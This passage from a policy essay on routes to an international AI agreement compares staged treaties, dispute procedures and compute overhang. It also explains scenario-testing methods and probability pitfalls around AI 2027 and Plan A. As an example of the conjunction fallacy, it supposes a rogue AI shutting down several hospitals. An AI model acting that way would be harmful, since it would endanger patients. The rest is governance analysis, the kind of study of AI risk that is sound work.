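5. **Solving for superintelligence.** Countries use the time to work on alignment, economic disruption, misuse and concentration of power.
6. **Safe superintelligence.** They apply the solutions and keep the safeguards in place.

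Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. They defend it by arguing that arms control has usually developed in stages and that governments can act now without being ready for the whole treaty. The early stages look a lot like Friedman's list, but everyone knows from the start that they lead to the treaty, so the first stage can include research on equipment that only the fourth will need. This could also be a weakness, since a government that objects to the treaty has a reason to refuse even the declaration.

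The first stage needs a summit and some research money, and it can build on a 2024 understanding between the two countries about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. This stage lowers distrust and begins to supply the missing verification technology. The process is most likely to stall between the third and fourth stages, because only the fourth puts the treaty's limits on training into force. Before then, governments mostly exchange information, run tests and negotiate. The appendix gives no dates for the stages and no event that would move countries from one to the next.

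Delay would make the treaty in this plan harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. If the first three stages took four years, the computing needed would fall by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would then take about 1.2 × 10²², barely above the level at which the treaty requires approval. Negotiators could lower the thresholds, but that would mean monitoring many more and much smaller clusters.

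The build-up to the treaty happens in stages, but monitoring expands quickly once it is in force. Inspectors begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters take up to two years. This schedule works only if governments have already found most of the chips, which is a good reason to start tracking them well before anyone agrees to limits.

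### Who settles a dispute?

An agreement reached early has to specify what happens when the parties disagree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, calls Plan A half a deal because the plan explains in detail how each country sees the other's research and how each can destroy the other's data centres, but gives no procedure for any response in between.

The critic takes an example from the scenario, in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns while it is in use. This frightens American regulators but not Chinese ones. The American president telephones Xi Jinping, the two threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. The critic replies that countries sign agreements to narrow the limits within which they bargain, as they do when the World Trade Organization handles a trade dispute. Few governments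 would put a growing share of their economy within a rival's reach without knowing how the two would settle disputes. The critic suspects that the scenario lacks a procedure for this because one acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries a casting vote.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had chosen well. He said he would gladly adopt a better design if someone proposed one. He argued that even without one, open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation. He told 80,000 Hours that he hopes a more formal process will eventually replace the shouting, with technical experts making many of the judgements.

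Kokotajlo's reply did not satisfy the critic, with some reason. It addresses whether the deal would be better than no deal, but the objection is that governments would not sign it. The critic adds that officials would be accepting a definite danger, that a rival could cripple their economy, in exchange for protection against a vaguer one. The rival might also use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but a dangerous AI project might show up only as a disagreement among experts. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* similarly points out that, even with inspections, somebody has to decide whether a discrepancy in the chip count is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project.

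Under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, an accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. An Executive Council can then investigate, demand more monitoring or call for sanctions. But the council's first members are the United States and China, and it needs consensus to order an inspection of a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection of itself. This procedure would probably help with misunderstandings, which may be the most common kind of dispute. But it provides no way to resolve a determined disagreement between the two main parties, so the critic still has reason for suspicion.

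If governments need a dispute procedure before they can sign an agreement, the case for building the agreement in stages is stronger. Two governments could test the procedure on disputes about late notices of training runs, where a bad ruling would do little harm, before relying on it for disputes about their data centres.

### Computing power as dry tinder

Plan A acknowledges that a collapse of the agreement would be more dangerous once the world had built more data centres. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might improve itself, argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the plan's safeguard may not be enough. He compares holding back software while data centres multiply to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

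By Davidson's reading of the plan, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He assumes that each tenfold increase makes an AI-driven burst of progress about 5 times faster, a figure he attributes to the AI Futures Project, so a 100-fold increase makes it about 25 times faster. A burst that would have lasted a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. With the factor of 3 that Kokotajlo gave Lawfare, it would take about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take time however many chips there are. For example, more chips would not shorten an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. The most extreme figures are therefore doubtful, but even a tenfold speedup would leave governments very little time to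 react.

Friedman cites the project's own estimate that the agreement would have a roughly 48% chance of failing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

Davidson doubts that mutually assured compute destruction would prevent this. Inspectors might notice cheating too late, or the cheat might defend its data centres. He worries most that the other side would choose not to act. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear attack would here discourage a country from destroying a cheat's data centres, because it would lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because by 2040 it has more than half as much compute as America but only about a tenth as much in the older chips that both sides keep in reserve.

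Kokotajlo wants the cost to be high so that nobody uses the threat in lesser disputes, such as those over tariffs. He told 80,000 Hours that if other countries decline to act, they have presumably judged the danger tolerable, with years of open research to draw on. This answer is reasonable for a dispute that develops gradually, but much less reassuring if countries have only a weekend to decide.

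Davidson proposes the reverse order, with software advancing before hardware. Governments would first ban new data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, they could still allow more hardware later, whereas a world that started with hardware would have to demolish enormously valuable buildings to change course. He admits that software ideas leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that researchers might have to rely on compact AIs whose reasoning people cannot read. Kokotajlo calls the proposal a very reasonable alternative but still leans toward hardware first, because algorithms cannot be uninvented and because spare compute would let developers use safer methods that need ten times as much of it. Davidson is unsure which order is safer overall, but prefers software first because it keeps both options open, which seems a good reason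 when the facts are this uncertain.

The argument supports putting some limit on hardware early, whether governments seek an agreement first or build one up in stages. It does not necessarily support slower diplomacy, because companies keep building data centres while governments exchange notices and test equipment, and no agreement restricts how the companies use them.

### Comparing the four orders

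These orders are partly compatible. The United States could limit research compute while opening a hotline to Beijing and paying for verification research. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at the AI evaluation group METR, describes Plan A as a crude stopgap deal that the parties make in a rush and improve later. But a government can trade a concession only once. If Washington relaxes export controls in return for notice of training runs, it cannot offer the same relief for a halt.

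| Order | What the first step needs | Barrier it lowers | Where it could stall | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad agreement early | Alarm in both capitals at once; chips that each side can account for | Fear that a rival will race ahead | Who leads, and who settles disputes | One incident leads both governments to propose binding limits within months |
| Small steps first | One topic on which both sides gain | Distrust and lack of practice | Relative power, once the easy measures run out | Both sides keep a narrow promise through a serious quarrel, while AI progress is slow enough to allow more |
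| Domestic rules first | American legislation or executive authority | Doubt that America is serious; weak regulators | China declines to match the rules | Chinese progress slows when American companies slow down, or Beijing adopts a similar limit |
| Planned staircase | A joint declaration and research funding | Distrust and missing verification technology | The move from testing to binding limits | A joint trial catches hidden training, and both governments then set a date for limits |

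## Which formal methods can test an order of events?

The four proposed routes to an international AI agreement differ mainly in what their supporters think each step requires or makes easier. A scenario writer using a formal method states these beliefs one pair of steps at a time, then works out which orders or combinations fit all of them. Backcasting and scenario scrutiny can also expose a missing step, but only if the writer notices it.

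Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, who developed one of the methods below, argues in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (2023) that formal techniques help because people can't keep enough connections in their heads. He is answering Herman Kahn, who by his account saw such techniques as a distraction from free thinking. Ten factors have 90 possible influences on one another, and in practice about half of them matter. If each factor can develop in three ways, there are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, combinations, and a writer relying on intuition will consider only a few of them.

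### Sorting steps by what they require

The American systems engineer John Warfield developed interpretive structural modelling in the 1970s. A group answers only yes-or-no questions about whether each step requires each of the others. Four steps produce 12 questions and 20 produce 380, although software can skip many of them because some answers imply others. For example, if an agreement requires working verification, and verification requires a research programme, then the agreement also requires the programme.

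The group then sorts the steps into levels. Every step that requires nothing else on the list goes into level 1. The group crosses those steps off, puts every step that requires nothing among the remaining ones into level 2, and continues until the list is empty. The earlier four-step example might come out like this:

| Step | What it requires | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure for regulation | Nothing | 1 |
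| Research programme on verification | Nothing | 1 |
| Working verification technology | Research programme | 2 |
| Agreement between rival states | Verification technology, and therefore the research programme | 3 |

A step's level shows the earliest place it could take in the order. Public pressure is in level 1 because it has no prerequisites, but no other step depends on it, so it could come at any time, even after the agreement. The method cannot record that pressure would help.

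The result also depends heavily on individual answers. For example, if existing inspection methods are good enough, the agreement no longer requires new technology and moves from level 3 to level 1, while the rest of the table stays the same. Two people who disagree about the order can therefore find out fairly quickly whether their disagreement comes from a single prerequisite.

Feedback loops are a bigger problem. Suppose a negotiator says the research programme requires an agreement, because neither state will let the other test equipment in its data centres without one. The agreement requires verification, and verification requires the programme, so the group can never cross off any of the three. They all end up in one block with no internal order.

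Splitting the steps into smaller ones often removes a loop. For example, a government can do laboratory research alone, sign a provisional agreement that covers only joint trials, finish the equipment in those trials, and then negotiate binding limits. Scher and colleagues' staged treaty roughly follows this pattern. But some loops remain however finely a writer divides the steps, as when companies' profits pay for lobbying that increases their profits.

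Methods that rank factors by their influence have a related weakness. *Stability of cross impact matrices* shows numerically that such a ranking can change significantly, and that a stable ranking does not always exist. It recommends caution in those cases, because a manager who acts on the ranking may focus on the wrong factor.

### Simulating events that change each other's chances

Theodore Gordon and H. Hayward published the first experiments with cross-impact analysis in 1968. The method uses probabilities instead of strict requirements, so it can represent a step that helps without being essential. An analyst first estimates how likely each event is, then how much each event, if it happened, would change the probability of every other.

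To simulate the events, a computer picks one at random and uses its estimated probability to decide whether it happens. If it does, the computer adjusts the probabilities of the events it has not yet decided. It repeats this until it has decided every event, then starts a new run with a new random order. After thousands of runs, the analyst can see how often each event happened and which events tended to happen together.

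A case with two events can be calculated by hand. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement has a 20% chance, working verification has a 40% chance, and working verification would multiply the odds of an agreement by four. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, so working verification would raise them to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance.

- If the computer decides the agreement first, it happens in 20% of runs.
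- If the computer decides verification first, the agreement happens in 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32% of runs.

With each order in half the runs, the overall figure is 26%. Putting verification first adds 12 percentage points, which an analyst would miss by looking only at the average. The simulation doesn't show that verification *will* come first, because the computer chose the order at random.

The starting probability in this example can also be misread. The expert who gave the agreement a 20% chance may have already allowed for the possibility of working verification. The 20% would then be an average over futures with and without verification. Futures with verification contribute 0.4 × 50% = 20%, so the agreement would have no chance without it, and the expert would have unintentionally made verification a prerequisite. An analyst should therefore ask whether each starting probability assumes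 that the other events have not happened or averages over whether they do.

Even a careful expert has little evidence for estimating how much a verification programme would change the odds of a treaty that nobody has ever negotiated. This is the main reason to use a method that asks for cruder judgements.

### Scoring which states fit together

Weimer-Jehle developed cross-impact balances in 2001 for a study of Europe's electricity markets and published the method in 2006. Users have since applied it to subjects including water supply and child obesity. *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, from Canada's Cascade Institute, describes its use in a model of interacting global crises. The standard software, ScenarioWizard, is free.

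The analyst lists the factors and gives each one a few possible states, such as "agreement signed" and "no agreement". The analyst then scores how strongly each state promotes or hinders every state of the other factors, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). A scenario here means one state chosen for each factor. Its consistency depends on a sum:

θⱼ(l) = the sum, over every other factor i, of C(zᵢ, l)

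Here zᵢ is the state chosen for factor i, C(zᵢ, l) is the score for that state's influence on state l, and θⱼ(l) is the total support for state l of factor j. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, the chosen state's total is at least as high as that of any other state.

The four-step example needs four factors with two states each. All of the scores below are invented.

| Influence | On "verification ready" | On "agreement signed" |
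|---|---|---|
| Strong public pressure | 0 | +2 |
| Weak public pressure | 0 | 0 |
| Research programme running | +2 | 0 |
| No research programme | −3 | 0 |
| Verification ready | | +2 |
| Verification absent | | −3 |

To keep the sums short, the totals for "verification absent" and "no agreement" are always 0. A positive total for "agreement signed" therefore means the agreement is signed, and a negative total means it isn't. Nothing in the example influences public pressure or the research programme, so each can be in either of its states.

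Under strong public pressure but without verification, "agreement signed" has a total of 2 − 3 = −1, so no agreement forms. If a research programme makes verification ready, the −3 becomes +2 and the total rises to +4. There are 2⁴, or 16, combinations of states, and only four are consistent:

| Public pressure | Research programme | Verification | Total for "agreement signed" | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
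| Strong | None | Absent | 2 − 3 = −1 | None |
| Strong | Running | Ready | 2 + 2 = +4 | Signed |
| Weak | None | Absent | 0 − 3 = −3 | None |
| Weak | Running | Ready | 0 + 2 = +2 | Signed |

No consistent combination has an agreement without a research programme. The order can be found by starting from the first row with the programme switched on. Each round recalculates every total at once, then moves each factor to its highest-scoring state. In the first round verification becomes ready, but the agreement's total is still −1 because verification was absent when the round began. In the second round the agreement's total is +4 and the countries sign. Under these scores, the programme comes before verification and verification before the agreement, although a round could represent a month or ten years.

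In the table, public pressure changes the totals but never the outcome, because with these scores the states sign whenever verification is ready. Someone who finds that implausible could score weak pressure at −3. The last row's total would then be −3 + 2 = −1, and an agreement would need both the programme and strong public pressure.

### What adding up scores leaves out

Adding up scores lets enough positive influences outweigh any barrier. Suppose a serious AI accident also adds 2 to "agreement signed". Strong pressure and the accident together then outweigh the absence of verification (2 + 2 − 3 = +1), and the states sign without verification. That is reasonable if verification only makes an agreement easier to reach. If verification is a true prerequisite, no combination of other influences should compensate for its absence, and the analyst has to add a rule that forbids an agreement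 without it. Interpretive structural modelling has the opposite weakness, because it records only prerequisites.

The list of consistent combinations can also hide a second route to the same outcome. Suppose a signed agreement would add 3 to "research programme running", because the two governments would fund the work jointly. The same four combinations remain consistent. Then suppose a summit under strong public pressure produces a signature before any research has begun. In the first round the programme starts and the agreement, with a total of −1, lapses. In the second round the programme's total is a tie, which leaves it running, and verification becomes ready. In the third round the states sign again.

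This route starts with an agreement but ends at the same point as the other one. With these scores, a research programme has to come before a lasting agreement, but not necessarily before the first agreement is signed. The four rows of the table alone do not show this.

Loops cause less trouble here than in a ranking, because two states can support each other within one consistent combination. But they can still prevent the rounds from settling. If an agreement calms the public, and a calmer public lets the agreement lapse, the factors may keep switching forever. The analyst then has a cycle instead of a final order, though the cycle might describe the politics accurately.

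### Simulated experts on Germany's energy transition

Four factors are easy to score by hand, but larger studies need many judgements. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had one language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, do the scoring by playing five experts discussing Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The experts covered policy, technology, infrastructure, society, and the European and global context. They were instructed to argue and not to agree too quickly, but they had to reach one conclusion on each item.

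The panel chose 15 factors with three states each, including the strictness of climate policy, the role of hydrogen and the speed of permitting. Scoring every state against every state of the other factors takes 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 judgements. The panel also rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5.

Ross and Ross then simulated 10,000 pathways from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps. For each pathway, they varied the scores at random, using larger variations where the panel had been less confident and larger ones in later years. They also added shocks that could persist from one period to the next. Because the simulation carried states forward from each period to the next, it produced sequences rather than the separate combinations that the standard method gives.

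Over time, more of the pathways became compatible with net-zero emissions. A second simulated panel of ten stakeholders, including industry, unions and environmental groups, compared four pathways and chose one in which clean technology becomes cheap by 2040 and climate policy becomes strict only in 2045. This choice seems to support making clean technology cheaper first, as Germany did with solar power.

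The order of events in this pathway is much weaker evidence than it looks, because it partly reflects chance. Climate policy was one of a few factors that changed randomly between periods, with probabilities the panel had set, and in this pathway it happened to change in 2045. The stakeholders also had instructions to prefer pathways that reached net zero by 2050, so the result is closer to a prescriptive scenario than to a prediction.

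A single model played all five experts, so they might argue with one another and still repeat the same mistake. Members of a human panel can share blind spots too, but they learned their subjects separately. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the experts, which would help somewhat. They report no comparison with human experts, so it is unknown whether a human panel would have given similar scores.

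The approach is more convincing as a way to explore many versions of a scenario. Ross and Ross estimate that it takes days instead of months, and they have published the panels' discussions, which run to more than 250,000 words. A reader who doubts a score can look up the reasons for it, change the score and rerun the analysis. Writers of AI scenarios could repeat the analysis with panels that hold different views about, say, Chinese politics, and see which steps keep their place in the order.

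### Judging the whole sequence

In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) object that cross-impact balances and similar methods define what makes a combination acceptable but return an end state, not a sequence of events. Ross and Ross's pathways are a partial exception. The Polyscene program searches for chains of events and applies its tests to the whole chain.

The analyst describes the starting situation, what each actor wants, and which events can happen, including each event's preconditions and effects. The analyst also picks the factors whose final values will distinguish the scenarios and sets the maximum number of events in a chain. Polyscene then looks for one acceptable chain for each outcome it can reach.

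The running example for Polyscene is a simplified version of the oil company Shell's scenario planning in 1972. A war breaks out in the Middle East, the United States resupplies Israel, the oil producers' cartel imposes an embargo, and the cartel then splits. Each event is possible when it happens, but the chain ends with a divided cartel enforcing a joint embargo. Polyscene rejects the chain because it contradicts a rule that an embargo needs a coordinated cartel. A similar rule could catch an AI scenario in which a state expels foreign inspectors but the inspection agreement continues unchanged.

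Polyscene also requires each action to advance its actor's aims, respond to another actor's action, or prepare for a later action that does one of these. This requirement resembles the incentives test in scenario scrutiny, except that a computer applies it to every chain. Actions after the first must also connect to earlier events.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tried Polyscene on relations between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. Limited to five events, it found eight outcomes, in which five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three of those pairs had exchanged attacks by 1 January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two, Iran with Ukraine and Russia with the United States, had not. None of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in Polyscene's outcomes actually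 went to war.

Five pairs picked at random would include all three actual wars only about 2% of the time. Random choice is too easy a standard, though, since anyone following the news in 2021 would have ranked Iran and Israel among the most likely pairs. Also, when the developers chose the six countries and wrote the rules, they already knew what had happened, even though they set the program's thresholds using news from 2020. The test shows that Polyscene can produce relevant outcomes from a past starting point, but not yet that it can do so when the outcome is still unknown.

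The events leading to those outcomes were less accurate. In its chain for the war between Russia and Ukraine, Russia makes demands, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support and threatens Russia, and Russia then masses its forces and attacks. The demands and the massed forces resemble what happened, but the appeal to Iran is a strange step between them.

A second test, on shipping, had a similar result. Polyscene found that container ships might divert from the Suez Canal, as they began to do in December 2023, but in its chain the cause was a blocked canal, whereas the real cause was attacks on ships in the Red Sea. It also missed the halts in production at European car plants in January 2024, because the limit was five events and a production line in the model could stop only after six: a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from the manufacturer's stock.

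An AI scenario with a tight limit on events could also leave out a treaty just because it needed many preparatory steps. A higher limit allows longer chains but takes more computing. When allowed seven events instead of five, the conflict model reached 11 outcomes, including one in which the wars between Russia and Ukraine and between Iran and the United States were both under way, as in June 2025.

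Polyscene's main drawback for a writer choosing between two orders is that it keeps only one chain per outcome. In the Shell example, it treats a war followed by a split in the cartel as equivalent to a split followed by a war, provided both lead to the same final situation. If a research programme could lead to an agreement, or an early agreement could fund the programme, it would return only one of the two chains. A writer could get around this by adding a factor that records which came first and using it to distinguish scenarios. Polyscene could then find a chain for each order, if both were possible, but would not show which was better or more likely.

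### Consistency, probability and disagreement

None of these methods can show that the opinions they rely on are true. Weimer-Jehle acknowledges this limitation in his own method, which studies people's mental models of reality and not reality itself. If everyone on a panel wrongly believes that China will never accept inspectors, the consistent scenarios will contain no inspectors, even if the arithmetic is correct.

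A consistent scenario is not necessarily likely. In the four-step example, two of the four consistent combinations include an agreement, but that doesn't give the agreement a 50% chance. Adding another factor to the analysis could change the count without changing the real chance of an agreement. Similarly, if 70% of Ross and Ross's simulated pathways reached a certain outcome, that would not be the outcome's probability. It would be its share under the panel's scores and the chosen amount of random variation, both of which might be wrong.

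This matters most for dangerous outcomes. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that versions of the method without probabilities are a problem in risk assessment, where an estimate may be too high but should not be too low. The invented scores above exclude a signed agreement without working verification, but governments might sign one, and a secret project might then exploit it. A planner would want to know about even a one-in-ten chance of this, but a consistency test removes that future from the list.

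The best argument for explicit scores is that other people can find the one they disagree with. Someone who thinks existing inspections are nearly good enough might change the influence of absent verification on the agreement from −3 to −1. Under strong public pressure the total becomes 2 − 1 = +1, and the states sign without waiting for a research programme. This critic and the original scorer agree on every other score, so they can look for evidence about inspections instead of arguing about treaties in general.

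This works only if the analyst reports the experts' disagreement instead of averaging their scores. The average of −3 and −1 is −2, which brings the total to 0 and makes signing and not signing equally consistent, a conclusion neither expert believes. It is better to run the analysis once with each expert's scores and report that they lead to different orders.

The experts could then ask for the hidden-training trial from the four-step example, with inspectors using only existing methods. If the inspectors repeatedly find the run, −3 becomes hard to defend. If they keep missing it, the case for funding the research programme first is much stronger.

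## How likely is a whole sequence, and how long would it take?

A consistent scenario can still be very improbable, because every one of its steps has to happen. The chain rule of probability gives the chance of the whole sequence:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × …

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a scenario has five steps: an alarming AI incident, a funded research programme on verification, equipment that works, an agreement between rival states, and five years in which both states keep it. If each step has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a chance of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each more likely than not, and may well conclude the same about the ending. Each step would need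 a chance of about 87% for the whole sequence to have an even chance.

The percentages also have to account for the order of events. If the agreement is as likely to come before the equipment as after it, half of the futures that contain both do not match the story.

### Why detail makes a story convincing

People often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer version of the same story. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the classic experiments on this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who was 31, outspoken and very bright, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% judged that Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman named the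 mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Another of their experiments is closer to scenario writing. In 1982 they questioned 115 professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then completely suspend relations that year. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension. The forecasters rated the longer story more than three times as likely, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

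Some psychologists object that people in such experiments may take "probable" to mean "plausible", or may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". These readings explain some of the answers, but they do less to explain the results of a bet Tversky and Kahneman offered to students. The students could win $25 if the series of colours they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. About 65% of those playing for real money preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same series without its first green, although the shorter series appears whenever the longer one does.

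Readers can make the same mistake with an AI scenario. "The United States and China sign a treaty in 2029" sounds less plausible than "After a rogue AI shuts down several hospitals, the United States and China sign a treaty in 2029." The accident may well make a treaty more likely if it happens, but the accident and the treaty together can't be more likely than the treaty.

Fewer people commit the fallacy when they are asked for numbers of cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked people a question about a health survey, and about 65% committed the fallacy when asked for percentages, but only about 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. A scenario writer could similarly imagine 100 futures and count those with a treaty in 2029, then how many of those also had the accident.

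### Why a long list can make an outcome look impossible

Multiplying can also make a sequence look less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is an article from August 2015 in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. At 50% for each stage, the chance came to about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

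One surprising result doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but the method has a real fault. A candidate who survives the early stages has probably turned out to be stronger than people thought, so the later stages deserve higher probabilities. Suppose Trump was either a strong candidate, with a 90% chance at each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance, and a forecaster in 2015 thought the two equally likely. The chance of surviving the first stage is then 50%. After that success, the chance that the candidate is strong rises to 90%, and the chance of surviving the second stage rises to 82%. The chance of surviving all six is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or about 27%. (The numbers are invented.)

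The same applies to treaties. The chance that China would admit American inspectors to its data centres may look like 10% today. It should be much higher in a future where the two governments have already signed an agreement to slow down and published lists of their chips, because they would be behaving differently from today's governments. A forecaster who uses 10% for this step in the sequence leaves out what the earlier steps would reveal about the two governments.

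Yudkowsky's second complaint is that the list may describe only one route. The five-step path to an agreement might have a 17% chance, a sudden deal after a war scare 10%, and an agreement that starts with domestic laws 15%. If the three routes don't overlap, the chance of an agreement is 42%, so the 17% for the five-step path understates how likely an agreement is.

People also hesitate to give a step a probability of 98% or 99%, even when the evidence supports it. Anyone who wants to make a treaty look unlikely can therefore divide it into ten stages, get people to give each a modest-sounding 90%, and multiply these to get about 35%.

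A writer can guard against both errors by estimating the probability of the ending twice, once directly and once by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If the two answers are far apart, at least one is wrong. The usual causes are a direct estimate inflated by a vivid story, a conditional probability that ignores the earlier steps, and a route to the ending that the multiplication left out.

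### How an easier step enters the sum

A barrier-lowering step raises the conditional probability of the step that follows. Let A be a research programme with a 70% chance of happening. Let B be an agreement with a 70% chance if the programme happens and a 20% chance if it does not. The overall chance of B is then

P(B) = P(A) × P(B | A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A) = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 55%.

The programme and the agreement both happen with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Multiplying the two overall probabilities would give 0.7 × 0.55, or 38.5%, because that calculation assumes the programme doesn't make the agreement more likely.

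Preparing for a crisis changes the same term. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that an AI crisis could produce significant international governance if decision-makers are well prepared. It recommends drafting treaty frameworks that governments can use at once and agreeing in advance which risks are unacceptable. These steps don't make a crisis more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a crisis has a 40% chance in some period, and that preparation raises the chance of a lasting agreement after one from 10% to 30%. The chance of reaching an agreement by this route then rises from 4% to 12%. An agreement by this route would still be unlikely, which is easy to forget when a scenario assumes the crisis happens.

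In a long chain, an early step that makes several later ones more likely matters more than its position suggests. Raising one of the five 70% steps to 90% increases the probability of the whole chain from about 17% to 22%, and raising two increases it to 28%.

### Adding up the time

Durations cause a similar problem, because delays have no upper limit. A step that usually takes 18 months cannot finish more than 18 months early, but it can easily finish five years late. Forecasters often describe such durations with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. The durations themselves then follow a curve with a hump on the left and a long tail on the right.

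A step with a median duration of 1.5 years is equally likely to take more or less time than that. If its spread, the standard deviation of the logarithm of its duration, is 0.8, it has about a two-in-three chance of taking between eight months and 3.3 years. For a median m and a spread s, the most likely duration is m × e^(−s²) and the mean is m × e^(s²/2). The table shows the results when four such steps must happen one after another.

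| Measure | One step | Sum over four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely duration | 0.8 years | 3.2 years |
| Median | 1.5 years | 6.0 years |
| Mean | 2.1 years | 8.3 years |

All three rows describe the same four steps, so the gap between 3.2 and 8.3 years comes entirely from the choice of measure. Only the means can be added this way, so 8.3 years is the mean of the total. If the steps are independent, the median of the total is about 7.5 years, not 6, because one long delay adds more time than several slightly faster steps save. The chance of finishing within six years is then about 30%, and within 3.2 years about 2%.

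The steps may not be independent. If AI is easier to build than expected, several steps may go quickly. In the extreme case, where all four are fast or slow by the same factor, the chance of finishing within 3.2 years rises to 21%.

Running steps side by side saves time, but the outcome still has to wait for the last one. Suppose an agreement in 2029 needs an alarmed American government, a willing Chinese one and a reliable count of chips, and each is 70% likely to be ready by then. If they are independent, the chance that all three are ready is 0.7³, or about 34%. For a 70% chance of having all three, each would have to be about 89% likely. If one incident would alarm both governments and make both start counting chips, the chance of having all three could approach 70%. If success on one made the others less likely, it could fall as low as 10%.

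When several steps run in parallel, the last one to finish also tends to take longer than a typical step. If three independent steps each take a median of 1.5 years, the median time to finish all three is 2.9 years.

The most useful number for ordering events is often the chance that one step finishes before another. Suppose verification equipment has a median of two years and the automation of AI research has a median of three, each with a spread of 0.8. If the two are independent, the equipment comes first only about 64% of the time, although a writer working from the medians would put it first by a year.

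### *AI 2027* and its most likely year

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2027* was the team's "best guess at each moment" of the most likely continuation. A story written this way tends to move too fast, because the writer picks the most likely duration for each step and leaves out the long tail of possible delays. Adding up those durations gives something like the 3.2 years in the example, even if the writer's own beliefs imply seven or eight.

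According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (very rapid progress once AI improves AI) moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on *AI 2027*. The team kept 2027 in the title, which was still his single most likely year. Hamamoto reports that when the team finished, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, was 2028, while the other members' medians ran from 2031 to 2035. Scott Alexander suggested reading *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean that events had about a 20% chance of moving that fast or faster.

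Someone can believe that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI and also that AGI will probably arrive later, as long as the later years together have more than half of the probability. How long AGI then takes to spread through the economy is also uncertain, for different reasons. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander suggests that the spread could be quick if AI handles its own installation and trains staff to use it, and he attributes much of the chance that it takes more than three years to regulation.

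Early results suggest that progress has been somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the scenario's team estimated progress at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. By August its estimate was 70–90%, according to Hamamoto. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At two-thirds of the pace, it would take almost 35 months and arrive in early 2028. At 70–90%, it would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028. This is weak evidence about the method because it is a single case, the pace has varied, and the team moved its dates earlier again in November 2026.

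Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan shouldn't depend on either end of the range. He rejects plans that assume superintelligence cannot come in 2027, as well as plans that rely on the crucial events happening that year and have no fallback if they don't.

### The odds on Plan A

Several probabilities given for Plan A are easy to confuse because they refer to different events. One is the 48% chance that the agreement fails or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. Another is the 3–15% chance that Plan A happens at all, which Friedman cites from individual authors.

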